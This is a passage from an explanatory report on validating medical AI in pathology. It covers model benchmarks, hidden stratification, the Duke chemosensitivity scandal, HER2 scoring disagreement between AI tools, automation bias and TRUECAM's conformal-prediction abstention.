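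Newer models can also be better from the start. In *Atlas 2*, Alber, Milbich and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on 5.5 million slides from three institutions. The table gives the 0-to-1 index on three image sets.

| Model | Lymph nodes | Several cancers | Oesophagus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.822 | 0.954 |
| Virchow2, retrained by Filiot and colleagues | 0.935 | 0.849 | 0.969 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.478 | 0.858 | 0.941 |
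| Mascaret (Midnight-12k, retrained by Filiot and colleagues) | 0.907 | 0.893 | 0.972 |
| Atlas 2 | 0.940 | 0.879 | 0.964 |

Atlas 2 has the highest average, 0.928, just ahead of Mascaret at 0.924. Aignostics, which built Atlas 2, also helped create the benchmark, so an independent test on other hospitals' slides would be useful. The retrained Virchow2 shows that much of the improvement doesn't require a new model.

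Training on a small number of slides with varied staining may also help. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours and found that some performed well on new stains and scanners, particularly after this kind of training.

### One segmentation model across six cancers

Some models already work well on data very different from their training data. In *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images*, Skrede, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline tumours on slides, using 20,270 images from 4,305 patients with bowel, womb, lung or prostate cancer. They then tested it on 3,068 other patients, some of whom had breast or bladder cancer.

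For tumours surgically removed in one piece, the average Dice coefficient was between 0.82 and 0.94 in every group, including the two breast cancer groups. When the team scanned one set of bowel cancer slides on five different machines, the averages ranged only from 0.83 to 0.85. Models trained on a single cancer did no better on that cancer and generally failed on others. Performance dropped somewhat on new patients, with Dice for bowel cancer falling from about 0.91 in the training groups to 0.85 in the external one.

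Two pathologists also outlined the tumours on 304 breast cancer slides.

| Comparison | Average Dice |
|---|---|
| First pathologist, two years apart | 0.91 |
| Model and first pathologist | 0.88 |
| First and second pathologists | 0.77 |

Skrede and colleagues acknowledge that their model had learned the style of the pathologist who outlined every training image. This may explain why the model seems to agree with that pathologist better than a second pathologist does. They don't report how closely the model matched the second pathologist, which would have been the fairer comparison. Their laboratory in Oslo also scanned all the slides except those from a public archive, though Dice scores on the archive slides still stayed above 0.83.

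The model's clear failure was on bladder cancers, which surgeons had removed in small fragments. It found no tumour in 108 of 332 images (33%), although every image contained some. It had often detected a faint signal that its final clean-up step then erased. Lowering the cut-offs in that step raised the average Dice score to 0.89.

### Hidden stratification

The 33% is an average. The model detected nothing in 38% of images of tumours confined to the bladder's lining, but in only 13% of images of tumours that had grown into the layer beneath. If the researchers had pooled all 3,629 external images, the 108 failures would have made up 3% of the total, and few people would have noticed them.

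Hidden stratification occurs when a model's good average accuracy hides its failure on a subtype grouped under a broad label. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) gives the example of a "lung cancer" label that covers both solid and subsolid tumours, which look different on a scan. It reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of medical images. The affected subsets tended to be rare, poorly labelled, hard to distinguish by eye, or linked to a misleading clue such as a site signature.

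The average can even favour the more dangerous model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cancers belong to an aggressive subtype.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Common cancers found (of 950) | 912 (96%) | 874 (92%) |
| Aggressive cancers found (of 50) | 20 (40%) | 45 (90%) |
| All cancers found | 93.2% | 91.9% |

A developer who looked only at the last row would choose the first model, which misses 30 of the 50 aggressive cancers instead of five.

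The 2019 study describes three ways to look for such failures. Experts can label the important subtypes before testing, they can search a model's errors for shared features, or a program can group similar images and compare the model's accuracy between groups. Labelling in advance is the most dependable method for subtypes doctors already know, but it takes expert time and can't reveal unexpected ones. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) found that automatic grouping can expose real gaps in performance. A clinician still has to work out what the images in a group share, which may be a tumour subtype or only a brand of scanner.

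### How to test for both problems

A developer should first divide the data by patient, as with samples from several parts of one tumour. Ebbert and Della Corte cite work in which including patches from the same patient in both the training and test sets inflated performance estimates by up to 41%. The developer should then divide the data by hospital, using cross-validation with one hospital in each fold.

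Diagnoses also need balancing within each hospital. In the example, keeping 100 cancerous and 100 benign slides from each hospital removes the link between hospital and diagnosis, but leaves only 400 of the 1,000 slides. Calculating accuracy separately for cancerous and benign slides at each hospital checks for the problem without discarding any slides. The model that recognises only the hospital classifies every slide from A as cancerous and every slide from B as benign, so the average of its accuracies on cancerous and benign slides is 50% at each hospital.

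Collecting slides from many hospitals isn't enough if each hospital supplies a different disease. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public archive, has tissue from more than 140 institutions, but each of its site codes stands for one institution and one type of cancer. A model that recognised the site code from a slide could therefore use it to identify the type of cancer.

A balanced test shows whether a model uses the shortcut, but not how often its positive results will be right in a clinic. When a disease is rare, half of the positive results can be false, as half of the positive reference labels were in Foody's simulation. The developer therefore also needs results on the hospital's natural mix of patients.

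Each subtype should have its own result and confidence interval. If a model finds 8 of 10 cancers of a rare subtype, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 49% to 94%, so the model could be missing about half of all cancers of that subtype. When a single hospital sees too few cases, several hospitals can pool their cases, provided the developer also checks that the missed cancers don't all come from one hospital.

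The last step is external validation, which means testing the finished model on patients from institutions that contributed nothing to its development. Ideally, those institutions stain and scan their own slides, and their own experts supply the labels, since a shared laboratory or annotator can hide a weakness in the model. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* (2026) describes how to simulate measured differences in the routine tissue stain. Such simulations can help explain a drop in accuracy, but they don't replace slides from a new hospital, where the patients also differ.

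The external data must also stay untouched until the model, its cut-offs and the planned analyses are final. Skrede and colleagues wrote their protocol beforehand and ran the main test once, so the poor bladder result is a fair measure of their original model. They chose the lower cut-offs after seeing that result, so the improved Dice of 0.89 needs confirming in another group of bladder cancer patients.

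## Making the analysis repeatable

Even a careful test at a new hospital gives the wrong answer if somebody has swapped two labels or shifted a column in the data file. In three trials at Duke University, doctors chose chemotherapy for cancer patients based on research that contained errors like these, as well as what federal investigators later found to be misconduct. Two outside statisticians spent at least 1,500 hours working out what had gone wrong, according to Goldberg, Baggerly and Coombes (2010).

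### Predicting drug response from cell lines

In 2006 Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke described a way to predict which patients a chemotherapy drug would help. They used the NCI-60, a panel of cancer cells that laboratories grow in dishes, with published measurements of how well each drug stops each cell line growing. The method had three steps:

1. For one drug, choose the cell lines that are most sensitive and most resistant to it.
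2. Find the genes whose activity differs most between the two groups.
3. Fit a model to those genes, then apply it to the gene activity in a patient's tumour.

The idea attracted attention because the panel covers every chemotherapy drug in use. The team reported success with seven drugs, and a later paper suggested that using the predictions could raise the response rate in one group of breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%.

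### What the reanalysis found

Doctors at MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use the method, so statisticians Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes tried to reproduce it. Because the papers did not fully describe the processing, the two had to infer it from the raw data and published figures. *Deriving Chemosensitivity from Cell Lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009) reports what they found.

For doxorubicin, the Duke team tested their model on 122 leukaemia patients, 23 of them sensitive and 99 resistant. The study they cited as their source had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant patients, almost the reverse. The training labels in the posted file were also reversed, and the "sensitive" group included a cell line whose name stands for "adriamycin resistant" (Adriamycin is a brand name of doxorubicin). Only 84 of the 122 test samples were distinct, and one appeared four times, labelled sensitive once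 and resistant three times. The team then posted a corrected list of 95 samples, but only 80 were distinct, and six of those were labelled both sensitive and resistant.

If the labels are reversed in only the training set or only the test set, the error is easy to notice, because a model that is right 80% of the time will seem to be right 20% of the time. If they are reversed in both, the model still scores 80% but selects for treatment the patients the drug is least likely to help.

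For cisplatin, the published gene names were off by one row from the measurements. After correcting the shift, Baggerly and Coombes could match 41 of the 45 entries. The other four were DNA repair genes that the Duke team had singled out as evidence that the signature made biological sense, and two of them weren't on the type of chip used to produce the data.

The team also had to combine predictions for patients who received several drugs. For one four-drug treatment, they added the four probabilities and subtracted their product. If each probability is 0.5, the result is 2 − 0.06 = 1.94, but a probability cannot exceed 1. Every combined value was above 1, so the team rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

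| Fault | Where | A check that would have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive and resistant reversed | Doxorubicin, pemetrexed | Compare the counts with the source, and look up one cell line with a known response |
| Repeated samples, some with both labels | Doxorubicin | Search for identical columns and repeated sample numbers |
| Gene names shifted by one row | Cisplatin, pemetrexed | Rerun the code and compare its gene list with the published one |
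| Genes that the chip doesn't measure | Cisplatin | Look up each gene in the chip's own list |
| Probabilities above 1 | Four-drug combination | Print the smallest and largest values |
| Each treatment's samples processed at different times | Breast cancer combinations | Plot the processing date against the treatment |
| A figure that belonged to cisplatin | Temozolomide | Regenerate the figure from the data |

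When Baggerly and Coombes corrected these errors and followed the same steps, the predictions were no better than chance.

### How the signatures reached patients

By 2008 three Duke trials were using the signatures to choose treatment, one in breast cancer and two in lung cancer. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a review requested after the scandal, found that the developers had not fixed their models before evaluating them and had used different cut-offs for breast and ovarian tumours. They had tested the cisplatin signature on ovarian cancer but not on tumour samples from lung cancer patients, whose treatment it then guided. In a March 2008 grant application, Potti called it "a little bit premature" to sort patients with the pemetrexed test, but a trial was already doing so.

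Bradford Perez, a medical student in Potti's laboratory, wrote a three-page warning that spring. Goldberg (2015), in *Duke Officials Silenced Med Student Who Reported Trouble in Anil Potti's Lab*, reports that Nevins persuaded Perez not to send it to the institute funding his research year and promised to recheck every dataset.

Duke suspended the trials in October 2009, after Baggerly and Coombes published their paper. A month later they told the university that 43 of the 59 ovarian samples used to validate the cisplatin signature were mislabelled and the other 16 matched no ovarian sample in the source data. According to the *Duke Scandal Timeline*, Nevins asked Duke to withhold this report from its external reviewers, and Duke agreed. The reviewers judged the predictors "scientifically valid", and the trials restarted in January 2010.

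They stopped again in July, after the newsletter The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes scholar. In October Nevins told his co-authors that he was retracting the cisplatin paper because of the faults in those 59 samples. Duke closed two trials in November and the third in February 2011. Goldberg reports that 117 patients enrolled, but the enrolment figures in the Institute of Medicine's report add up to 127.

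Duke argued that the trials had not endangered patients, because most of the treatments were standard or widely used. That is a weak defence of the tests. The lung cancer specialist David Carbone told The Cancer Letter that a bad test can do more harm than giving everyone a proven drug, because it may steer some patients away from a treatment that works.

### Error and misconduct

In *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015), the Office of Research Integrity found that Potti reversed the response of 24 of 133 subjects in a manuscript on doxorubicin, and switched the recurrence label of 46 of 89 samples used to validate a lung cancer score. It also found that he changed drug-sensitivity values in cisplatin data supplied to the National Cancer Institute, and claimed in a grant application that six of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only four had enrolled and none had responded. The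 findings also cover nine published papers, all since retracted. Potti settled without admitting or denying the findings.

A score no better than a coin toss would be wrong on about 45 of the 89 samples, so the 46 switched labels would be enough, if well chosen, to make it look almost perfect.

The findings do not mention the shifted gene names, which Potti and Nevins acknowledged in January 2007 and which look like an ordinary mistake. The reversed cell-line labels are harder to classify, because the same swap can come from carelessly coding 0 and 1 or from wanting better results, and a data file alone rarely shows which. A dated record of who changed each label, and why, would often show the cause.

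Rerunning the code exposes a shifted row but not labels that someone altered beforehand. Duke's external reviewers had this problem because their data came from Potti and Nevins. Perez had proposed the remedy, getting each dataset directly from its original source, in a memo two years earlier. The Cancer Letter's *ORI's Deal with Potti Doesn't Address The Role Duke Deans Played* (2015) notes that the settlement did not address the university's responsibility.

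### When the labels are right and the analysis is wrong

Perez also described leakage, which means that information from the test cases reaches the model before the test. The laboratory chose its genes by comparing all the sensitive and resistant samples, and only then held some back for cross-validation. If 10,000 genes have nothing to do with a drug, about ten will still differ between the two groups at p < 0.001 by chance. Those ten will then seem to predict the held-back samples too, because the same samples helped to select them. To prevent this, even when the labels are correct, the developer has to choose the genes afresh in each round of cross-validation, using only that round's training samples.

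The docetaxel signature shows signs of a related problem. According to slides from MD Anderson Cancer Center, 14 of the signature's 50 genes matched 14 consecutive genes in another team's list of 92. That team had chosen the 92 because they separated responders from non-responders in the same patients Duke used for testing. Information about the test patients apparently entered the published gene list, though this doesn't prove that it entered the model.

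OvaCheck, a blood test for ovarian cancer, failed because of how researchers had produced and processed its data. It grew out of a 2002 paper that claimed to detect the disease from protein patterns. In *Forensic Bioinformatics*, Baggerly (2011) reports batch effects (differences caused by when or how a laboratory processed the samples), a flawed design and improperly calibrated software. He does not list mislabelled patients among the faults. A company was already advertising the test when the FDA stepped in, and the test never reached clinical use.

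If a laboratory runs all the cancer samples on Monday and all the healthy ones on Tuesday, a model can use any overnight drift in the machine to predict the diagnosis instead of the biology, just as it can use a site signature. Running the samples in random order prevents this and takes almost no extra work.

### Why gene lists barely overlap

Some results fail to repeat even when nobody has made a mistake. Early studies of breast cancer produced several sets of genes that predicted survival, but the sets had almost no genes in common. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, reanalysed one dataset and found that the genes selected depended on which patients were used to select them. They explain that many genes are correlated with survival, that these correlations are nearly equal, and that the correlations fluctuate strongly from one group of patients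 to another.

A correlation r measured in n patients has a standard error of roughly

(1 − r²) / √(n − 1).

Suppose one gene's true correlation with survival is 0.30 and another's is 0.25. In a study of 100 patients, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, nearly twice the gap between them. If the errors are independent, the weaker gene will rank higher 35% of the time. With 1,000 patients, this falls to 11%. When about 70 genes are selected from thousands, the lists from two small studies will therefore mostly differ.

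Differences between tumours add to the instability. If one study includes twice as many hormone receptor-negative cancers as another, genes that matter mainly in those cancers will rank higher in its list.

Different gene lists can still give similar predictions. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, pooled 1,372 breast cancer samples from eight datasets and built gene signatures from subsets of various sizes. Two signatures built from 600 samples shared an average of only 17% of their genes, but even with 300 samples, the signatures' predictions agreed 95% of the time. Developers should judge repeatability by whether patients get the same prediction, and be wary of any claim that the listed genes drive the disease.

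Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) found, in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, that survival in 295 patients was linked to gene sets from studies of laughter after meals, bullied mice and the location of skin cells. They also compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random gene sets of the same size. Twenty-eight (60%) were not significantly better than the random sets, and 11 were worse than the typical random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly linked to survival.

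Cell division explains why even random gene signatures are linked to survival in breast cancer. The activity of more than half of the genes measured rises or falls with growth, so almost any large set of genes reflects the growth rate. After Venet and colleagues adjusted for it, the link with survival almost disappeared for both published and random signatures. Cell division may also have helped the random signatures that ORACLE's developers tested in lung cancer.

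*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* defends one such signature. It objects that the three unrelated gene sets had fairly weak effects, that nobody had predicted the direction of the effect in advance, and that Venet and colleagues tested those sets in only one group of patients. The second objection is fair, because a prediction that states a direction is less likely to come true by chance. The third is only partly fair, because the main comparison gave similar results in a second group of patients.

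Testing a signature in several patient groups helps in some cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a test of more than five million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted outcome in all three of the first patient groups, and none of those did so in a fourth. In breast cancer, where growth rate matters in every patient group, a random signature could pass several such tests. Comparing a signature with random gene sets and a simple measure of growth is a better test, and it takes only a few lines of code.

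### Variation between training runs

Retraining can also produce a different model when the data, labels and code stay the same. Developers usually try to prevent this by fixing the random seeds. *mlf-core* (Heumos, Ehmele and colleagues, 2021) shows that this isn't enough on graphics processors, which add up many numbers at once in no fixed order. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the last digit. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can grow over millions of steps.

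Heumos and colleagues trained a model ten times to distinguish liver cancer from healthy tissue by gene activity. Without controls on randomness, the importance scores of the top ten genes varied considerably between runs. A researcher looking for drug targets might pick a different gene after each run. In a separate test on handwritten digits, forcing the software to do its calculations in a fixed order gave identical results on identical machines, but not on different hardware. Training also often took longer.

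Fixing the random seed makes a run exactly repeatable, which helps with finding bugs and auditing a result. It doesn't make the result stable, because another seed may give a different result. If five seeds give accuracies of 81%, 84%, 85%, 86% and 89%, a paper that reports only the 89% is misleading, even if that run can be repeated exactly. The developer should report the whole range and how many patients change category between runs, since two models can each be 85% accurate and disagree on up to 30% of patients.

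### A working procedure

1. **Keep every reader's original answer.** Store labels as words, such as "sensitive", and attach them to a sample number. Baggerly and Coombes trace many mix-ups to codes of 0 and 1, and to tables that people matched by row order.
2. **Add changes without overwriting.** Each entry should give the date, the person, the reason and whether that person had seen the model's prediction. Each training run should name the version of the labels it used.
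3. **Lock the test data, the model and the cut-off.** Before testing, the developer can give an outsider a checksum, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone edits it.
4. **Share code that runs from the raw data to the final figures.** It should list the software versions and check for duplicates, impossible values and unexpected counts.
5. **Repeat the training** with different seeds and different samples of patients.
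6. **Have an independent group rerun everything before the model guides treatment.** They should get the data from the original source. If privacy rules forbid copying records, they can work inside the hospital.

Here is how the record for one breast cancer slide might look.

| Date | HER2 score | Person | Reason | Saw the model's answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 0 | Pathologist A | First reading | No |
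| 5 March | 1+ | Pathologist B | Independent reading | No |
| 20 March | 1+ | Pathologist C | Settled the disagreement | No |
| 8 June | 0 | Developer | "Outlier" | Yes |

From the full record, a reviewer can see that the developer overruled two pathologists after seeing the model's answer, and can count how many other labels changed in the same way. A database that kept only the latest value would show only the 0.

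Baggerly and Coombes adopted part of this routine, writing reports that keep the text and code in one file. They found that this takes longer at first but often makes up the time when someone has to revise an analysis months or years later. The independent rerun takes the most time of any step, although it would take far less than 1,500 hours if the code and data arrived in working order.

### What the checklists ask

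Four current checklists cover labels in medical AI. TRIPOD+AI, STARD-AI and CLAIM list what authors should report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge a study's quality and risk of bias.

| Checklist | Studies covered | Questions about the reference standard and labellers |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Prediction models | How and when did assessors determine the outcome? If it needed judgement, what were their qualifications and demographic characteristics? Were they blinded? |
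| STARD-AI (2025) | Diagnostic accuracy | What was the reference standard, in enough detail to repeat it, and why that one? Did its assessors know the AI's result? |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Prediction models | Did every patient's outcome follow the same suitable definition? Did assessors decide it without knowing the predictors? |
| CLAIM (2024 update) | AI in medical imaging | Where did the annotations come from, and how qualified were the annotators? How much did they vary? |

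CLAIM covers disagreement between readers most directly. PROBAST+AI's question about predictors is awkward to apply in pathology because the label usually comes from the same slide that the model takes as input.

Authors can answer all these checklist questions truthfully and still publish a file with reversed labels, because they only have to provide a description and nobody has to open the file. Under TRIPOD+AI, authors report whether their data and code are available, but they may answer that they are not. Requiring authors to share data may also achieve little if nobody checks. Baggerly cites a survey of 18 gene-activity papers from a journal that required authors to deposit their raw data. The surveyors could reproduce the results of two papers, and for ten they lacked what they needed to try.

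## Checking whether different tools lead to the same treatment

Two AI tools can give the same patient different scores even if each tool is well tested and repeatable. The difference affects the patient's care only if the scores fall on opposite sides of a treatment threshold, so hospitals need to know how often the tools' scores differ and how often the difference would change treatment.

### Which HER2 boundary decides treatment

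The lowest qualifying score for trastuzumab deruxtecan depends on the patient. The table summarises the breast cancer uses for which this score matters most, based on the FDA label revised in May 2026.

| Patient | Lowest qualifying result |
|---|---|
| Metastatic, hormone receptor-positive, cancer has grown despite hormone treatment | 0+ (any membrane staining) |
| Metastatic, already had chemotherapy | 1+ |
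| Early-stage, before surgery or with cancer remaining after initial drug treatment | 3+ or a positive gene test |

Suppose one tool scores a tumour 0+ and another scores it 1+. A woman in the first row qualifies for the drug either way, but a woman with hormone receptor-negative cancer who has had chemotherapy qualifies only if her hospital uses the second tool.

*Changes in HER2low and HER2-ultralow status* reports AI scores and microscope readings for distant metastases from 47 patients, and the two differed in seven. In six of these, the microscope reading was ultralow and the AI score was low. In the seventh, the microscope reading was null and the AI score was ultralow. If all seven patients belonged in the first row, only the seventh would gain access to the drug from the AI score. If all had receptor-negative cancer and had already received chemotherapy, only the other six would.

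Low HER2 scores matter mainly in metastatic disease. The early-stage uses of T-DXd (Enhertu) that the FDA (2026) approved in May cover only HER2-positive cancer, as does the European approval described in OncLive's *T-DXd Gains EU Approval in Residual HER2+ Early Breast Cancer* (2026). In the TALENT trial, patients with HER2-low early cancer received T-DXd before surgery. *Enhertu Before Surgery Falls Short in HER2-Low Early Breast Cancer* (Feldman, 2026) reports that only 3% to 9% of patients in each group had no invasive cancer left at surgery, too few to change care.

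The same boundary may soon determine which patients with metastatic disease receive a second drug. OncLive's *Trastuzumab Pamirtecan Improves PFS in HR+, HER2-Low Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2026) describes a trial of 541 patients in which the drug delayed progression modestly but significantly longer than chemotherapy did.

### Ten models score the same slides

The Digital PATH project, run by the US advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, compared ten independently developed AI models on 1,124 slide images from 733 breast cancer patients. All the slides came from one hospital laboratory in Antwerp, which used the same antibody and type of scanner throughout. The models had no access to the pathologists' scores, and nobody corrected their output.

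Seven of the ten models scored the slides on the usual scale from 0 to 3+, giving 21 possible pairs of models. Three breast pathologists also scored the slides. The table shows median agreement between pairs, with kappa in brackets, as reported by Stewart in *Digital and Computational Pathology Tool Harmonization (PATH) Project*.

| Question | Two models | Model and pathologist | Two pathologists |
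|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+? | 65.1% (0.51) | 65.1% (0.51) | 70.4% (0.57) |
| 0 or higher? | 85.6% (0.57) | 84.6% (0.57) | 85.1% (0.61) |
| At least 2+? | 79.9% (0.59) | 81.1% (0.58) | 86.3% (0.67) |
| 3+ or lower? | 97.3% (0.86) | 96.7% (0.84) | 96.6% (0.84) |

The models are consistent about strong staining (3+). Their agreement is high partly because 3+ is uncommon, but kappa corrects for this and is still 0.86.

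The pathologists agreed with each other slightly more than the models did on the full scale, but with three pathologists there were only three pairs to compare. Their advantage was mostly at the boundary between 1+ and 2+. They agreed no more often than the models on whether a slide was 0 or higher. *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models*, the project's main paper, reports that average agreement on a score of 0 was only 65.3%, so when one model scored a slide 0, another scored it higher about a third of the time.

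The project had no reference standard, so these figures can't show which model was right or whether the pathologists were more accurate than the models. The project also used only one laboratory, which removed differences in staining and scanning that would probably increase disagreement between hospitals.

### Why the scores differed

The models' cell counts and staining measurements suggest that their disagreements came more from assessing the stain than from identifying cancer cells. This fits the pattern in the table, since faint staining is the hardest to assess.

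A pathologist also reviewed 50 slides with unusual disagreements, including 32 that at least one model scored 0 and another scored 3+. Problems on these slides included staining artefacts, crushed cells, and stained benign or DCIS cells that a model could mistake for invasive cancer. Some tumours stained unevenly, which was also associated with disagreement among pathologists in the Brazilian study.

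The developers then rescored these slides without knowing the original scores. Agreement generally improved where the problem was an artefact or stained DCIS, but difficult cases remained, such as samples with few tumour cells. These causes are plausible but unproven, because the team chose slides that had produced disagreement and the wider analysis was exploratory.

Friends of Cancer Research's *Evaluating AI Agreement in HER2 Assessment Using Whole-Slide Imaging* raises another possibility, that the stain itself is the limitation. Many HER2 tests were designed to detect very high levels of the protein and may not reliably distinguish between low levels, which would limit the benefit of better software.

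### How many of 100 patients would be affected?

Median agreement was 65.1%, so two typical models would give different scores to about 35 of 100 patients. The other rows of the agreement table suggest that about 14 of these patients would get a 0 from one model and a higher score from the other, and about three would get a 3+ from only one model. The remaining 18 or so would get a 1+ from one model and a 2+ from the other.

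Most of those 18 would get the same treatment, because a 2+ with a negative gene test counts as HER2-low, just as a 1+ does. Treatment differs only if the gene test would have been positive, because a patient scored 1+ never gets that test.

Suppose one in ten of these 18 patients would have a positive gene test, and half of the 14 disputed zeros have faint staining that both tools would report. The number who could get a different treatment then depends on the type of patient.

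| Disagreement | Metastatic, receptor-positive, after hormone treatment | Metastatic, receptor-negative, after chemotherapy | Early-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+ and 2+ (18 patients) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 and higher (14) | 7 | 14 | 0 |
| 3+ and lower (3) | Up to 3 | Up to 3 | Up to 3 |
| Total | Up to 12 | Up to 19 | Up to 5 |

These estimates are rough because the two assumptions are only illustrations and the median for each row of the agreement table may come from a different pair of models. Only 64 of the 1,124 samples were from stage IV disease, so the first two columns also assume that the models would disagree equally often about metastatic cancer. Even so, the number of different treatments is well below 35 in every column, and it varies almost fourfold depending on which patients a hospital treats.

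Agreement can be much lower for a less typical pair of models. *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models in Assessing HER2 in Breast Cancer*, a conference poster from the project by McKelvey, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues, includes the full results for two models that agreed on only 46% of slides. The first model scored 36% of slides as 0, and the second scored 11% as 0. There were 284 slides that only the first model scored as 0, and eight that only the second did.

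This one-sided difference is probably easier to fix than random disagreement. The first model apparently gives a 1+ only when there is more staining, so lowering its cut-off could remove many of the differences. But deciding which model's cut-off to change would require a reference that both developers accept.

### When a pathologist follows wrong advice

Hospitals usually have a pathologist check an AI tool's answer, which should catch some errors. But people can give the tool too much weight, a tendency called automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists.

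The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They did this first on their own and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI tool's estimate on the screen. For half of the images they had only ten seconds. The tool was real and made substantial errors on about half of the images.

The researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumour DNA, miss a mutation and so mislead the oncologist.

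In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the expert's estimate crossed the threshold to the same side as the tool's. This corrected an error in 29 cases and overturned a correct judgement in 38 (7% of all estimates). The average error still fell, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Both results can be true because an expert's estimates can become more accurate on average while some move to the wrong side of the threshold. If the true figure is 50% and she changes her estimate from 70% to 55%, the error falls by 15 points, but the sample was suitable for sequencing either way. If the true figure is 24% and she changes her estimate from 24% to 26%, the error rises by only two points, but the decision changes. A developer who reports only average error can therefore miss wrong decisions near the threshold.

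The 7% may overstate the effect of the tool, because some experts would have changed their answers on a second reading anyway. The study had no group that read the images twice without AI. Every expert used the tool on the second reading, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The 7% rate would also differ with a more accurate tool.

The statistical analysis gives stronger evidence that the tool influenced the experts. In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the tool's. The tool's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. Wrong advice overturned correct judgements equally often with and without the time limit, but the average error in those cases was 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it. More experienced experts relied on the tool less.

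These weights also show why AI can make clinicians agree more without making them more accurate. If two experts' initial estimates differ by 20 points and both then see the same AI estimate, their revised estimates should differ by about 0.55 × 20 = 11 points. The AI estimate cancels out of this calculation, so the gap shrinks by the same amount whether the AI is right or wrong.

### How TRUECAM declines a slide

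A tool can also decline to answer when it is unsure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, developed TRUECAM, a framework that adds this ability to existing models. They tested it on distinguishing two common types of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma.

TRUECAM first checks how far a slide differs from the training slides and rejects those that seem foreign. It also removes tiles that don't help to distinguish the two cancers, such as inflamed normal lung. A method called conformal prediction then decides whether to give one answer or two. In its standard form it works as follows:

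1. Set aside some slides with known diagnoses that the model didn't train on. For each, calculate 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded diagnosis.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate, α, and sort the n results from lowest to highest. The cut-off q is the result at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new slide, keep every diagnosis for which 1 − p is no more than q.
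4. If one diagnosis remains, report it. If both remain, decline the slide.

With 99 slides and an error rate of 5%, q is the 95th result. If q is 0.70, a diagnosis stays on the list when its probability is at least 30%. A slide with probabilities of 80% and 20% keeps one diagnosis, while a slide with 60% and 40% keeps both, so the tool does not classify it.

The method guarantees that the list will contain the recorded diagnosis for at least 95% of patients on average. The single answers can be right less often than that, because a list with both diagnoses can't be wrong and so all the errors fall among the single answers. If the tool lists both diagnoses for 40 of 100 patients and is wrong about five of the other 60, its error rate among those 60 is 8.3%.

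In one test with a 5% error rate, TRUECAM reduced the number of misdiagnosed patients from 14 to fewer than four and gave no diagnosis for about 15. Part of this gain came from its other components, which made the model more accurate even when it diagnosed every case.

The guarantee assumes that new slides come from the same population as those used to set the cut-off. Zhang and colleagues broke this assumption by mixing lung cancer slides with an equal number from bladder, womb, eye and adrenal cancers. Without screening, the share of lists containing the right diagnosis fell from the intended 95% to about 48%. This is close to what one would expect, because neither answer can be right for the half of the slides that aren't lung cancer, and 95% of the other half is 47.5% of the total.

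Screening helps, but setting it to catch 99% of the foreign slides also rejected 39% of the lung cancer slides. TRUECAM can use a more lenient setting and compensate by declining more of the remaining slides, which kept the share close to 95% over a wide range of mixtures.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only agreement with the recorded diagnosis. If pathologists mislabelled the slides used to set the cut-off, TRUECAM will reproduce their errors while still meeting the guaranteed error rate. The 5% rate is also an average, so the rate for a rare subtype could be much higher.

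Declined slides go to a pathologist, whose diagnoses can later help update the tool. Zhang and colleagues did not test this step. The declined slides probably include those on which pathologists disagree most, so a single pathologist's diagnosis may not be reliable either.

For HER2, a hospital could have the tool decline a case when the treatment is uncertain, instead of whenever the score is. A woman who qualifies for the same treatment with either 0+ or 1+ doesn't need a second reading just because the tool can't distinguish those scores, but she does need one if it can't distinguish null from 0+.

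### Prospective evidence from three English hospitals

Reader studies have found that AI can increase agreement between pathologists. *Augmented interpretation of HER2, ER, and PR in breast cancer* (Jung, Song and colleagues, 2024) reported this for 201 cases. Such studies can't show what happens when hospitals use a tool in routine care. Finding that out requires following new patients.

The Articulate Pro study evaluated AI-assisted reporting of prostate biopsies at three National Health Service hospitals. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, published in 2026, covers 1,613 cases, 1,049 of which pathologists reported with a commercial AI tool. In one phase, at two of the hospitals, pathologists recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the tool's.

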